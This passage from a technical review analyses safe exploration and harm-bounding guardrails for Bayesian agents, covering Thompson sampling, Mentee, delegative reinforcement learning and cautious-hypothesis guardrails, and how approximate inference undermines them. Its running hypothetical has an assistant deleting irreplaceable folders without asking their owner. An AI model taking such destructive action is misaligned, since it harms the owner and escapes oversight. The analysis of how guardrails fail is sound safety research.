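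The last sum in the bound then grows at least elevenfold with every round. Over ten rounds it exceeds 2.5 billion, so keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires a combined error smaller than about four trillionths of $\alpha_4$. A designer might do better to use an agent that plans only one round ahead and add up the single-round bounds. If the bound on the probability of failure is 1.5% for each of ten decisions, the total is at most 15%, provided the assumptions hold in every round.

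The other parts of the theorem have similar limits. One part uses a meter that runs from 0 to 1 to track the gradual loss of human control, and it guarantees only that the probability of the meter passing 0.9 over ten rounds without a failure is at most 96%. Another part gives a condition under which people benefit overall, but the condition requires the agent's expected task value, in the worst case across rounds, to be at least $B$. Since no task value exceeds $B$, the condition can hold only if this worst-case value equals $B$, and it then permits no error.

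Nayebi describes the framework as a guide to what designers should estimate, and leaves open how to learn the components well enough. He also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. Checking for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

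## Checking whether the agent still explores safely

An agent that doesn't know what people want or how the world works has to learn partly by trying things, and some actions it could try lead into traps. Safe exploration means learning without falling into one.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent might need no brake

Many reinforcement learning agents explore by a fixed rule, such as choosing a random action in 1% of steps, regardless of the damage that action might do. A Bayes-optimal agent instead tries an untried action only if it expects to gain more from the knowledge than it expects to lose by trying. The expected loss includes every trap the agent considers possible. If the agent's beliefs are right, a separate limit on exploration could reduce its expected performance but not improve it.

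Suppose the assistant has $n$ folders of the same kind, so either hypothesis A is true of all of them or hypothesis B is, and nobody is available to ask. Deleting one folder reveals which hypothesis is true. Under A the assistant can then delete the rest for +1 each, and under B it stops after losing 1000. Deleting the first folder therefore has an expected value of $0.998n - 2$. This is −0.004 with two folders, so the exact agent leaves them alone, and 0.994 with three, so it deletes one. It accepts a 0.2% chance of destroying irreplaceable records because it expects a larger gain from the other folders, which is sensible if 1000 is the right measure of the loss.

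In an online discussion of safe exploration, one alignment researcher argued that designers need to restrain an agent's exploration only if it can't calculate the value of information properly. Designers could also supply the information another way, such as through people, so that the agent needn't explore. The other participant agreed about the ideal case but said the right uncertainty could be very hard to obtain, and that it was unclear how to build such an agent or verify that one had been built.

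An agent with approximate inference falls under the exception. In the folder example, the assistant makes the trial once $n$ exceeds $1000w/(1-w)$, where $w$ is its weight on B. It waits until there are 21 folders if it overestimates B's probability as 0.02, but needs only one folder if it underestimates that probability as 0.0005.

The argument also covers only exploration the agent plans itself. In much of deep reinforcement learning, the designer's training algorithm adds random variation from one episode to the next, regardless of the agent's own estimate of the value of information.

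### Safe by its own prior

Even an agent with exact inference is safe only according to its own beliefs, and its prior can stop it from exploring at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves the second point for AIXI, an idealized agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and maximizes expected reward. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and any small $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s expected average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above $\varepsilon$.

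The construction starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds one more environment, $\nu$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ behaves exactly like $\xi$. As soon as the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ pays nothing forever. The new prior weights $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$. Both make the same predictions along $\pi$, so following $\pi$ never produces evidence against $\nu$, and its share stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ is then worth at most

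$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any departure is worth at most 0.091 to the agent, so it keeps following a policy with value 0.11 even if a far better one is available. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such a prior can keep the agent in any loop of states that gives some reward.

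Nobody would choose that prior on purpose, but ordinary priors produce milder versions of the effect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two actions. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming and 1/4 to the second action paying from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a normalized value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most 0.455. From then on, a Bayes-optimal agent sticks with the first action, even if the second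 starts paying at step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

Inference error can make the agent stop exploring earlier. Trying the second action at the start is better than never trying it only if the agent assigns a probability above 1/11 to the hypothesis that this action already gives reward. If approximate inference lowers that probability from 0.25 to 0.08, the agent skips the trial and never sees the evidence that would have corrected the error. Underestimating the probability of a trap can instead make the agent explore too much, and it discovers that error only by falling into the trap.

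### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a popular substitute for planning over future beliefs. The agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. It explores because the draws vary, and it explores less as the posterior narrows.

In the folder case the assistant draws A with probability 0.998 and then deletes the folder, even though its posterior is exact. An agent that maximized expected value would never do this. Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis according to its probability, regardless of how much is at stake. The assistant will not ask the owner either, because it treats its draw as certain. If A is true, deleting at once is better than asking, which carries a penalty of 0.1, and if B is true, doing nothing is better than asking.

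The method's reputation comes from bandit problems. In each round the agent chooses one of $k$ arms and receives a random reward from it. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always choosing the best arm. With exact inference and suitable priors, the method's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. No arm in these problems has permanent consequences, so a bad choice loses only one round's reward, and the agent learns about the arm it chose.

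### How a narrow approximation starves itself of evidence

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether this guarantee still holds when the posterior has a small, constant error. Their first example had two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent's prior was misleading, with means of 0.1 for the first arm and 0.9 for the second, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two approximations that had the correct means but were 4.5 times and 0.3 times the correct width. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds, both approximations did worse than exact sampling, for different reasons.

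With the wide approximation, the agent tried both arms often and collected good data, but kept exploring as if it had little. After 50 trials of each arm, exact draws would favour the worse arm in under 1% of rounds, while draws 4.5 times as wide would still favour it in about 29%.

The agent using the narrow approximation seldom collected the data. At the start, the better arm comes out ahead in 13% of exact draws and 0.008% of narrow ones. Once the agent has learned that the second arm yields only 0.5, these figures rise to 21% and 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent with narrow draws has about a two-thirds chance of going another 100 rounds without trying the better arm. Its exact posterior for that arm would still be wide, but its draws don't reflect that uncertainty.

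Phan and colleagues confirmed this explanation by separating the choice of arms from the collection of data. A narrow approximation's regret fell significantly when it used data that an exact sampler had collected, and an exact sampler did about as badly as the narrow approximation when it used the approximation's data. The narrow approximation's poor performance therefore came mostly from the data it collected. The wide approximation collected data as good as the exact sampler's, so its regret came mostly from its choice of arms.

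### Three theorems about approximate Thompson sampling

To cover many inference methods at once, Phan and colleagues measure error with a family of divergences,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right),$$

where $p$ is the posterior and $q$ the approximation. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which variational methods usually minimize. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

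The paper's first theorem concerns $\alpha$ above 0. For any error limit, however small, some approximation stays within it in every round and still makes the agent pick the worse of two arms with a constant probability. One such approximation divides the posterior density by some $r > 1$ wherever the first arm is better, and moves the freed probability to where the second is better. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is then at most $\log r$, and the agent picks the second, worse arm with probability at least $1-1/r$. An error of 0.01 allows a wrong choice in about 1% of rounds indefinitely, so the regret grows in proportion to $T$. If the worse arm were deadly, the agent would have at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. More data doesn't help, because this approximation distorts even a posterior that is nearly certain.

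The second theorem concerns $\alpha$ below 1 and describes starvation. It assumes that trying the second arm reveals nothing about which arm is better. Let $z$ be the prior probability that the second arm is better, and suppose the approximation removes every hypothesis under which the first arm is better. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log(1/z)$. The agent always picks the second arm and learns nothing relevant, so the exact posterior probability that the second arm is better stays at $z$, and the divergence doesn't change. With $z = 0.998$, the divergence is 0.002 in every round, the same as for the assistant that drops hypothesis B.

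Learning can prevent this only if the agent tries the first arm, because otherwise the posterior never becomes nearly certain that the first arm is better. If the posterior did become nearly certain, an approximation that still favoured the second arm would have a very large $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and a limit on the error would rule it out.

That reasoning suggests a fix, which the third theorem proves works for $\alpha$ at or below 0. In round $t$ the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $p_t$ and otherwise uses its approximation. The probabilities $p_t$ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, for example $p_t = 1/t$. The agent then tries every arm infinitely often, so under the theorem's assumptions about rewards and priors, the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm. Because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is bounded, the approximation concentrates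 on that arm too. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, even if the error limit is large.

The theorem is useful in practice because factorized variational fits and small ensembles tend to be too narrow. In ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy introduced, the agent keeps a set of models and acts on one drawn at random. According to Phan and colleagues, the earlier analysis implies that with

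$$M \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2kT}{\epsilon^2\delta}$$

models, the regret exceeds that of exact Thompson sampling by at most $(\epsilon+\delta)\Delta T$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and worst arms. For ten arms, 1,000 rounds, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this requires about 38,000 models and still allows an extra loss of up to 11% of $\Delta$ per round. Adding forced exploration gives regret that grows more slowly than $T$, with a number of models proportional to $\log T$.

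Phan and colleagues tested the repair on 50 arms with correlated priors over 3,000 rounds, using an ensemble of five models and a factorized variational fit. They forced exploration at a rate of $50/t$, or about 250 random choices in total, five per arm. Regret fell for both methods. In the two-arm problem, forced exploration helped the narrow approximation but not the wide one, as the theorems predict.

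### Bounding both divergences

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) avoid forced exploration in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* by placing a stricter condition on the approximation. If $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ both stay below a constant for every arm, their algorithm has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, in problems where each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1. The constant need not be small, because as evidence accumulates, the exact posteriors of a good arm and a bad one move so far apart that the arms remain distinguishable under any approximation within the limit.

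Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to their own selection rule, not to Thompson sampling. The rule gives each arm a score that its true average reward is unlikely to exceed under the approximate posterior, then picks the arm with the highest score. They set the probability of exceeding the score at roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. An earlier version of the rule used $1/t$, but errors in the posterior distort such extreme scores too much. They also proved that bounding $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ alone is not enough for their rule or for Thompson sampling. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the approach to arms whose rewards depend linearly on known features. In that setting, Thompson sampling keeps its usual rate when two divergences are bounded, but bounding only one is not enough.

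These conditions protect the average reward over many rounds, but they don't necessarily protect the folder. If the assistant lowers the weight on B from 0.002 to 0.000005, the weight is 400 times too small, but both divergences stay below 0.01. The assistant then deletes the folder because it won't give up even 0.1 in reward to ask first.

Huang and colleagues' rule also scores untried arms optimistically. With the simple form of the rule used in their experiments and a uniform prior, an untried arm scores 0.9 in round 100, while an arm that gave a reward in 70 of 99 trials scores about 0.76. The agent will therefore try every arm early on, which helps it learn but is fatal if one of the arms is a trap.

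### Forced exploration where traps exist

Phan and colleagues' repair has the same problem. Suppose one of ten arms destroys the agent, and the agent never picks that arm except when it explores at random. At a rate of $1/t$, it hits the deadly arm in round $t$ with probability $1/(10t)$, so its chance of surviving $T$ rounds is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{10t}\right) \approx 0.94\,T^{-0.1}.$$

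The table compares this with exploration at a rate of $1/t^2$. The number of random trials is the average per arm if the run does not end early.

| Rounds | Random trials per arm at $1/t$ | Survival at $1/t$ | Random trials per arm at $1/t^2$ | Survival at $1/t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.44 | 0.235 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

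The theorem requires the exploration rates to add up to infinity, but whenever they do, the agent's chance of survival tends to zero. If the designer lowers the rates so that their sum is finite, the agent may survive, but the theorem no longer applies and the agent may never try the best arm. In a version of the 50-arm experiment with one deadly arm, forced exploration at $50/t$ would leave the agent a 0.6% chance of surviving all 3,000 rounds.

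A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't face this dilemma, because it can decide that a suspicious arm isn't worth trying. A designer who adds forced exploration to make up for a poor posterior removes the ability to skip such arms, which is what made the exact agent cautious.

One option is to make mistakes recoverable. If the assistant copies every folder before deleting it and keeps the copies long enough for the owner to notice, a random deletion no longer destroys anything. This works for files, but not for messages the assistant has sent or money it has spent.

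### Agents that must try everything

Better inference would not remove the danger if the agent still has to learn everything. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. This standard is weak, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it easily when nothing it could do from there would be better. Even so, Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent is almost certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", by which they mean that it loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself.

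The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it attempts some course of action only finitely many times, although the opportunity recurs forever. Another computable environment looks identical so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt fails in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. If one of the things the agent can try has at least a fixed chance of destroying it, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues say that their conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

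Thompson sampling with exact inference is one of them. In general environments, the agent acts on each draw for longer and longer. It draws hypotheses under which a dangerous action is best less and less often, but it never stops drawing them. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the standard advice that adding Thompson sampling can alleviate AIXI's failure to learn when its prior is bad, but in a dangerous world the theorem would then apply to the agent.

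The result applies to an agent that has an infinite future and can't rule out any computable environment. It doesn't show how soon destruction comes, and an agent with a narrower set of hypotheses might learn everything relevant without entering a trap. Its main lesson for designers is that eventual optimality is the wrong goal for a general agent in a dangerous world.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps a posterior over environments and another over policies that the mentor might be following. When it doesn't defer, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching:

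$$\beta = \sum_{m}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\right\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability of deferring to the mentor. $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by following the mentor for $m$ steps, measured as the KL divergence between future and current beliefs. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly Mentee favors learning.

Two theorems describe Mentee's behaviour in the limit. The first is that its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Mentee begins with only a finite amount to learn, so its expected information gain can't stay above any fixed positive amount forever. The second is that Mentee comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the results of the mentor's policy and won't choose a policy it expects to earn less. The paper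 states that this doesn't make Mentee safe overall. The mentor makes the exploration safe, but Mentee can still destroy itself through a wrong prediction while trying to earn reward.

The experiment used a grid of 100 cells, each of which held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. All the agents planned with an approximate tree search, so the result is some evidence that the design tolerates imperfect planning. Their beliefs split into separate parts for each cell, which made inference easy, so the experiment provides little evidence about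 approximate posteriors.

An approximate posterior could disable both of Mentee's protections at once. In the folder case, the exact Mentee already gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.998, so it has very little to learn. Its rule for deferring doesn't consider how much is at stake, so if this is its only uncertainty, it defers in at most about 0.1% of steps with $\eta = 0.1$, the value from the experiment. It is still safe, because when it acts alone it calculates that deletion has a negative expected value. If the approximation drops hypothesis B, Mentee expects to learn nothing, never defers, and deletes the folder.

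### Delegative reinforcement learning

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. It bounds the agent's regret relative to the best policy followed from the start, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts as regret. The example of the two doors, one hiding a trap, showed that no algorithm can achieve this without help.

The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing a finite Markov decision process together with an advisor's policy. The advisor, which can take over any step, must be "sane", which means that it never enters a trap and takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$ in every state. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

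1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, it draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks that every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes is safe under all of them.
3. If the action fails the check, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

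The check fixes Thompson sampling's fault in the folder case. The assistant may draw A and want to delete the folder, but it delegates if B is still under consideration and a sane advisor would never delete the folder under B. The check uses B's probability only to decide whether B is still under consideration, so an approximate posterior can give B half or double its correct probability without changing the result, provided that B stays above the threshold.

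Discarding hypotheses is itself an approximation, and Kosoy's bound includes a penalty for it. Starting from equal prior weights, with rewards scaled so that regret lies between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most

$$C\left(\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{u}{\eta}} + \frac{u}{\eta^2}\Big(|\mathcal{A}|+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)\right), \qquad u = (1-\gamma)\,T\ln N,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, $\bar t$ a measure of how much a recoverable mistake loses and $C$ an unspecified constant. The first term covers the chance of discarding the truth. Lowering $\eta$ reduces it but increases the last two terms, because the agent has to delegate more often before it can rule anything out. With the best choice of $\eta$ and $T$, regret falls in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ as the agent's horizon grows.

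These terms are hard to keep small when the threshold must be low. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and ten actions, the advisor picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, and $C$ and $\bar t$ are both 1. Keeping the first two terms at 0.01 each requires $\eta = 0.00001$ and $T = 100$. For the last term to be 0.01 as well, the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, has to be about $10^{16}$ steps. The bound is also an average over hypotheses, and Kosoy notes that a bound for the worst hypothesis is $N$ times larger.

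The algorithm is a good model for an approximate agent because its proof allows for lost hypotheses. However, it still assumes that the agent computes the probabilities exactly before comparing them with $\eta$. If a sampler loses the true hypothesis for some other reason, the bound does not cover this, and the check may approve actions that the advisor would never take.

The assumption about the advisor is also strict. The usual model of a noisily rational person gives every action a positive probability, so under that model no advisor in a world with traps is sane. For an agent using that model, every action would pass the check. A designer could instead require the advisor's probability of taking an action to be above some small positive number, but the theorem doesn't cover that version. Agents that plan for the worst plausible world-model rely on a mentor in a similar way, though they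 aim to bound the probability of harm rather than the amount of regret.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

Engineers use a related method, safe Bayesian optimization, to tune robots and other machines without a human advisor. The algorithm starts from settings known to be safe and tests new ones gradually. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives each setting $x$ an estimated performance $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It tests $x$ only if $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ is above a safety threshold.

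The guarantee requires a $\beta$ large enough that, with high probability, the true performance stays above the lower limit at every setting. The formulas for such a $\beta$ need a bound on how irregular the true function can be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that implementations typically use heuristic values instead, which invalidates the guarantee. They propose a version with valid bounds, but point out that engineers seldom know the bound on irregularity it needs.

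By a rough calculation, a setting that only just passes with the heuristic $\beta = 2$ has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process describes the uncertainty correctly. After 100 independent tests of such settings, the chance of at least one violation is 90%. If an approximate fit gives half the correct standard deviation, the risk per test rises to 16%, and the chance of at least one violation reaches 82% after ten tests.

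Fiedler and colleagues' other algorithm doesn't use the posterior to check safety. It approves a setting only if the results at nearby settings, combined with a known limit on how steeply performance can change, guarantee that the setting is safe. The algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose which approved setting to test next. An error in the approximate posterior can waste tests, but it can't make the algorithm approve an unsafe setting as long as the limit is correct.

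## Checking whether a bound on the probability of harm still holds

Some safety results require the agent to keep considering one pessimistic hypothesis, which can matter even when its posterior probability is tiny, rather than to estimate average harm accurately. The guarantee can therefore hold despite large errors elsewhere in the posterior, but an almost exact approximation can lose it by dropping that hypothesis.

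### Why the true hypothesis keeps some of its weight

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a guardrail, which is a check that blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. Suppose one of several theories of the world is correct, but nobody knows which. If the guardrail uses the estimate that most theories support, it may disregard the correct theory. If it instead uses the highest estimate from any credible theory, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate, provided that the correct theory counts as credible.

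Exact updating makes it possible to define "credible" in a way that almost always includes the truth. Let $p_t$ be the posterior probability of the true hypothesis after $t$ observations. Let $P^*(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$ under the true hypothesis, and $\bar P(z)$ its average probability across all the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies $p_t$ by $P^*(z)/\bar P(z)$, so the average value of $1/p_{t+1}$ is

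$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P^*(z)\,p_t} \;=\; \frac{1}{p_t}\sum_z \bar P(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_t}.$$

For example, in the folder case, suppose hypothesis B is true and the assistant initially gives it a probability of 0.01, so the inverse of that probability is 100. The owner throws away a file with probability 0.18, which raises the inverse to 496. Otherwise the inverse falls to 13.1, so its probability-weighted average is still 100.

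Ville's inequality states that if a positive quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches $1/d$ times its starting value is at most $d$. Applied to the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability, it implies that, with probability at least $1-d$, the posterior never falls below $d$ times the prior, however long the agent runs. This bound is nearly tight. Suppose the true hypothesis has a small prior and gives the first observation probability $d$, while its only rival gives that observation probability 1, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis falls to nearly $d$ times its prior and stays there.

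The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and treats a hypothesis as credible if its posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $d$ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-d$ the true hypothesis is credible at every step. Whenever the true hypothesis is credible, the highest estimate of harm among the credible hypotheses is an upper bound on the true risk.

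Suppose a guardrail for the folder blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If it averages over the posterior, it estimates a 0.2% chance of harm from deletion and allows it. The cautious guardrail, with $d = 0.05$ and a prior of 0.01 on B, needs $\alpha$ below 0.0005. At $\alpha = 0.0004$, B is credible and predicts certain harm, so the guardrail blocks deletion. It would still block deletion if the approximate posterior gave B a weight of only 0.0005, at which an agent that maximizes expected value would delete the folder. It would also block deletion if 0.0005 were the exact weight, even though deleting would then be the better choice.

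A simpler guardrail applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the harm estimate of the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true hypothesis is the most probable, another hypothesis can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. This guarantee tolerates large approximation errors. For example, a true hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.9 remains the most probable under any approximation with a total variation error below 0.4. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the true hypothesis takes to become the most probable, and an agent that bases its actions on what it has learned doesn't produce independent observations.

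### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment uses a bandit with ten arms and episodes of up to 25 steps. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent at random. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold equals the average value of the best arm, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe.

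The agent starts with a uniform prior over the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors. The posterior was almost certainly exact, because a program can apply Bayes' rule to 1,024 hypotheses with Gaussian noise at every step and the paper describes no approximation. The results therefore show how the guardrails behave with exact inference, not how they respond to errors in the posterior.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several limits on acceptable risk. A guardrail that knew the hidden vector allowed almost no deaths at low limits, but many at a limit of 10%, since taking a 10% risk 25 times is fatal 93% of the time. The guardrail that averaged over the posterior also prevented deaths at low limits and allowed frequent deaths at higher ones. The cautious guardrail depended strongly on $\alpha$. It seldom rejected anything when $\alpha$ was close to 1, so the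 agent often died, and it rejected nearly everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, and sometimes allowed more deaths with less reward.

Only low values of $\alpha$ come with a useful guarantee, because the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below $d/1024$. A calculation from the paper's settings shows how restrictive this is. At the first step every vector is credible, and the worst case for any arm is that all its features add to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so an arm with three features has a worst-case risk of 13%, although its average risk is only 2.3%. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail accepts only arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

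In a further test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail, and the researchers compared the cautious estimate with the true risk. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. The overestimates were mainly for safer actions, where they matter less.

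### How much error the guardrail can absorb

With $d = 0.05$ and a prior probability of 1/1024, the theorem's lower bound on the true hypothesis's posterior weight is about 0.00005. An approximation with a total variation error of that size can remove the true hypothesis entirely, and the guardrail's estimate then no longer bounds the true risk. Even a perfect sampler would need about 61,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing a hypothesis with that weight at least once.

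The guardrail copes much better with errors that shrink the weight without eliminating it. Suppose the approximate posterior gives the true hypothesis at least $1/c$ of its correct weight. Then the same proof works if the designer divides the limit on $\alpha$ by $c$:

$$\alpha < \frac{d\,P(\theta^*)}{c},$$

where $P(\theta^*)$ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. An approximation that might halve the weight requires half the threshold. The total variation error can be large in the meantime, because misplaced weight among other hypotheses does no harm as long as the true one stays credible. The drawback is that a lower threshold admits more hypotheses, and the bandit experiment shows what happens to an agent whose guardrail considers too many.

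$c$ is harder to measure than to use. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.00005 can lose 99.9% of that weight in the approximation while $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ rises by only about 0.0003. A designer therefore needs a limit on the ratio between each hypothesis's exact and approximate weights, and a small average error doesn't guarantee one.

Losing the true hypothesis can also make the rest of the posterior unstable. The paper gives the example of a fair coin and an agent with only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The agent keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other. If an approximation has dropped the fair-coin hypothesis, the agent will be confidently wrong again and again.

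### Errors that build up

An agent that uses each approximate posterior as the prior for its next update can gradually lose the true hypothesis. The table shows how much of the correct weight remains if every update removes the same share.

| Loss per update | After 100 updates | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

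After 1,000 updates with a 1% loss per update, $c$ is about 23,000, and the bandit's guardrail would need a threshold of about two billionths. To keep $c$ below 2 over the same period, the loss per update has to stay below 0.07%.

Errors that vary in direction do much less damage. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by an extra factor $e$, and the average of $1/e$, given the observation, is at most $1+\eta$. The average of $1/p_t$ can then grow by a factor of $1+\eta$ per step, so the probability that the weight falls below $d$ times the prior at some point in the first $T$ updates is at most

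$$d\,(1+\eta)^T.$$

If $e$ averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1%, $\eta$ is about 0.0001, and the bound on the failure probability rises from 5% to 5.5% over 1,000 updates. If $e$ is always 0.99, $\eta$ is about 0.0101, and the bound exceeds 1 over the same number of updates, so it provides no guarantee.

A systematic loss therefore matters much more than random errors of the same size. A factorized variational fit can remove weight from extreme hypotheses at every update. Each weight in a particle filter is correct on average, but the filter can lose a hypothesis entirely, which makes $1/e$ infinite. Recomputing the posterior from the original prior and the full history prevents errors from accumulating, but it takes more computation as the history grows.

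### Open problems and a trained predictor

The paper leaves open two problems that matter especially for approximate agents. One is how to search for a cautious hypothesis. Before every action, the guardrail has to find the credible hypothesis that predicts the most harm. The researchers suggest training a network to propose candidates, but warn that approximating the set of credible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior, because the set must include every dangerous hypothesis above the threshold, while an approximate posterior can be useful if it gets most of the weight right.

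The other problem is approximation error. The researchers ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's mistakes and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find actions whose risk the predictor underestimates, but they don't propose an answer to either question.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design from LawZero, an AI safety research organisation. They would train a predictor to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Most of its training data would record that somebody made a claim, without treating the claim as true, so that the predictor learns to assess claims instead of imitating the people who make them. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. If the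 predictor understates a small probability of harm by a factor of $c$, the error in log-odds is about $\log c$, and the designer can allow for it by lowering the limit by the same amount.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, except on a shrinking share of the questions it is given in use. If its error on a question is at most $\varepsilon$, the guardrail can still enforce a limit on the probability of harm by lowering its threshold by $\varepsilon$. For a 0.1% limit, it would block anything with an estimate above $0.001-\varepsilon$. This stops working once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.001, because the guardrail then blocks everything. An error of 0.002 is enough to hide hypothesis B. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare questions, and they leave corrections for limited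 computation to future work.

Their main safety theorem takes a different route. It concerns harms that require many false reassurances that fit together, and it bounds the probability that training produces a predictor dangerous enough to cause such a harm even behind the guardrail:

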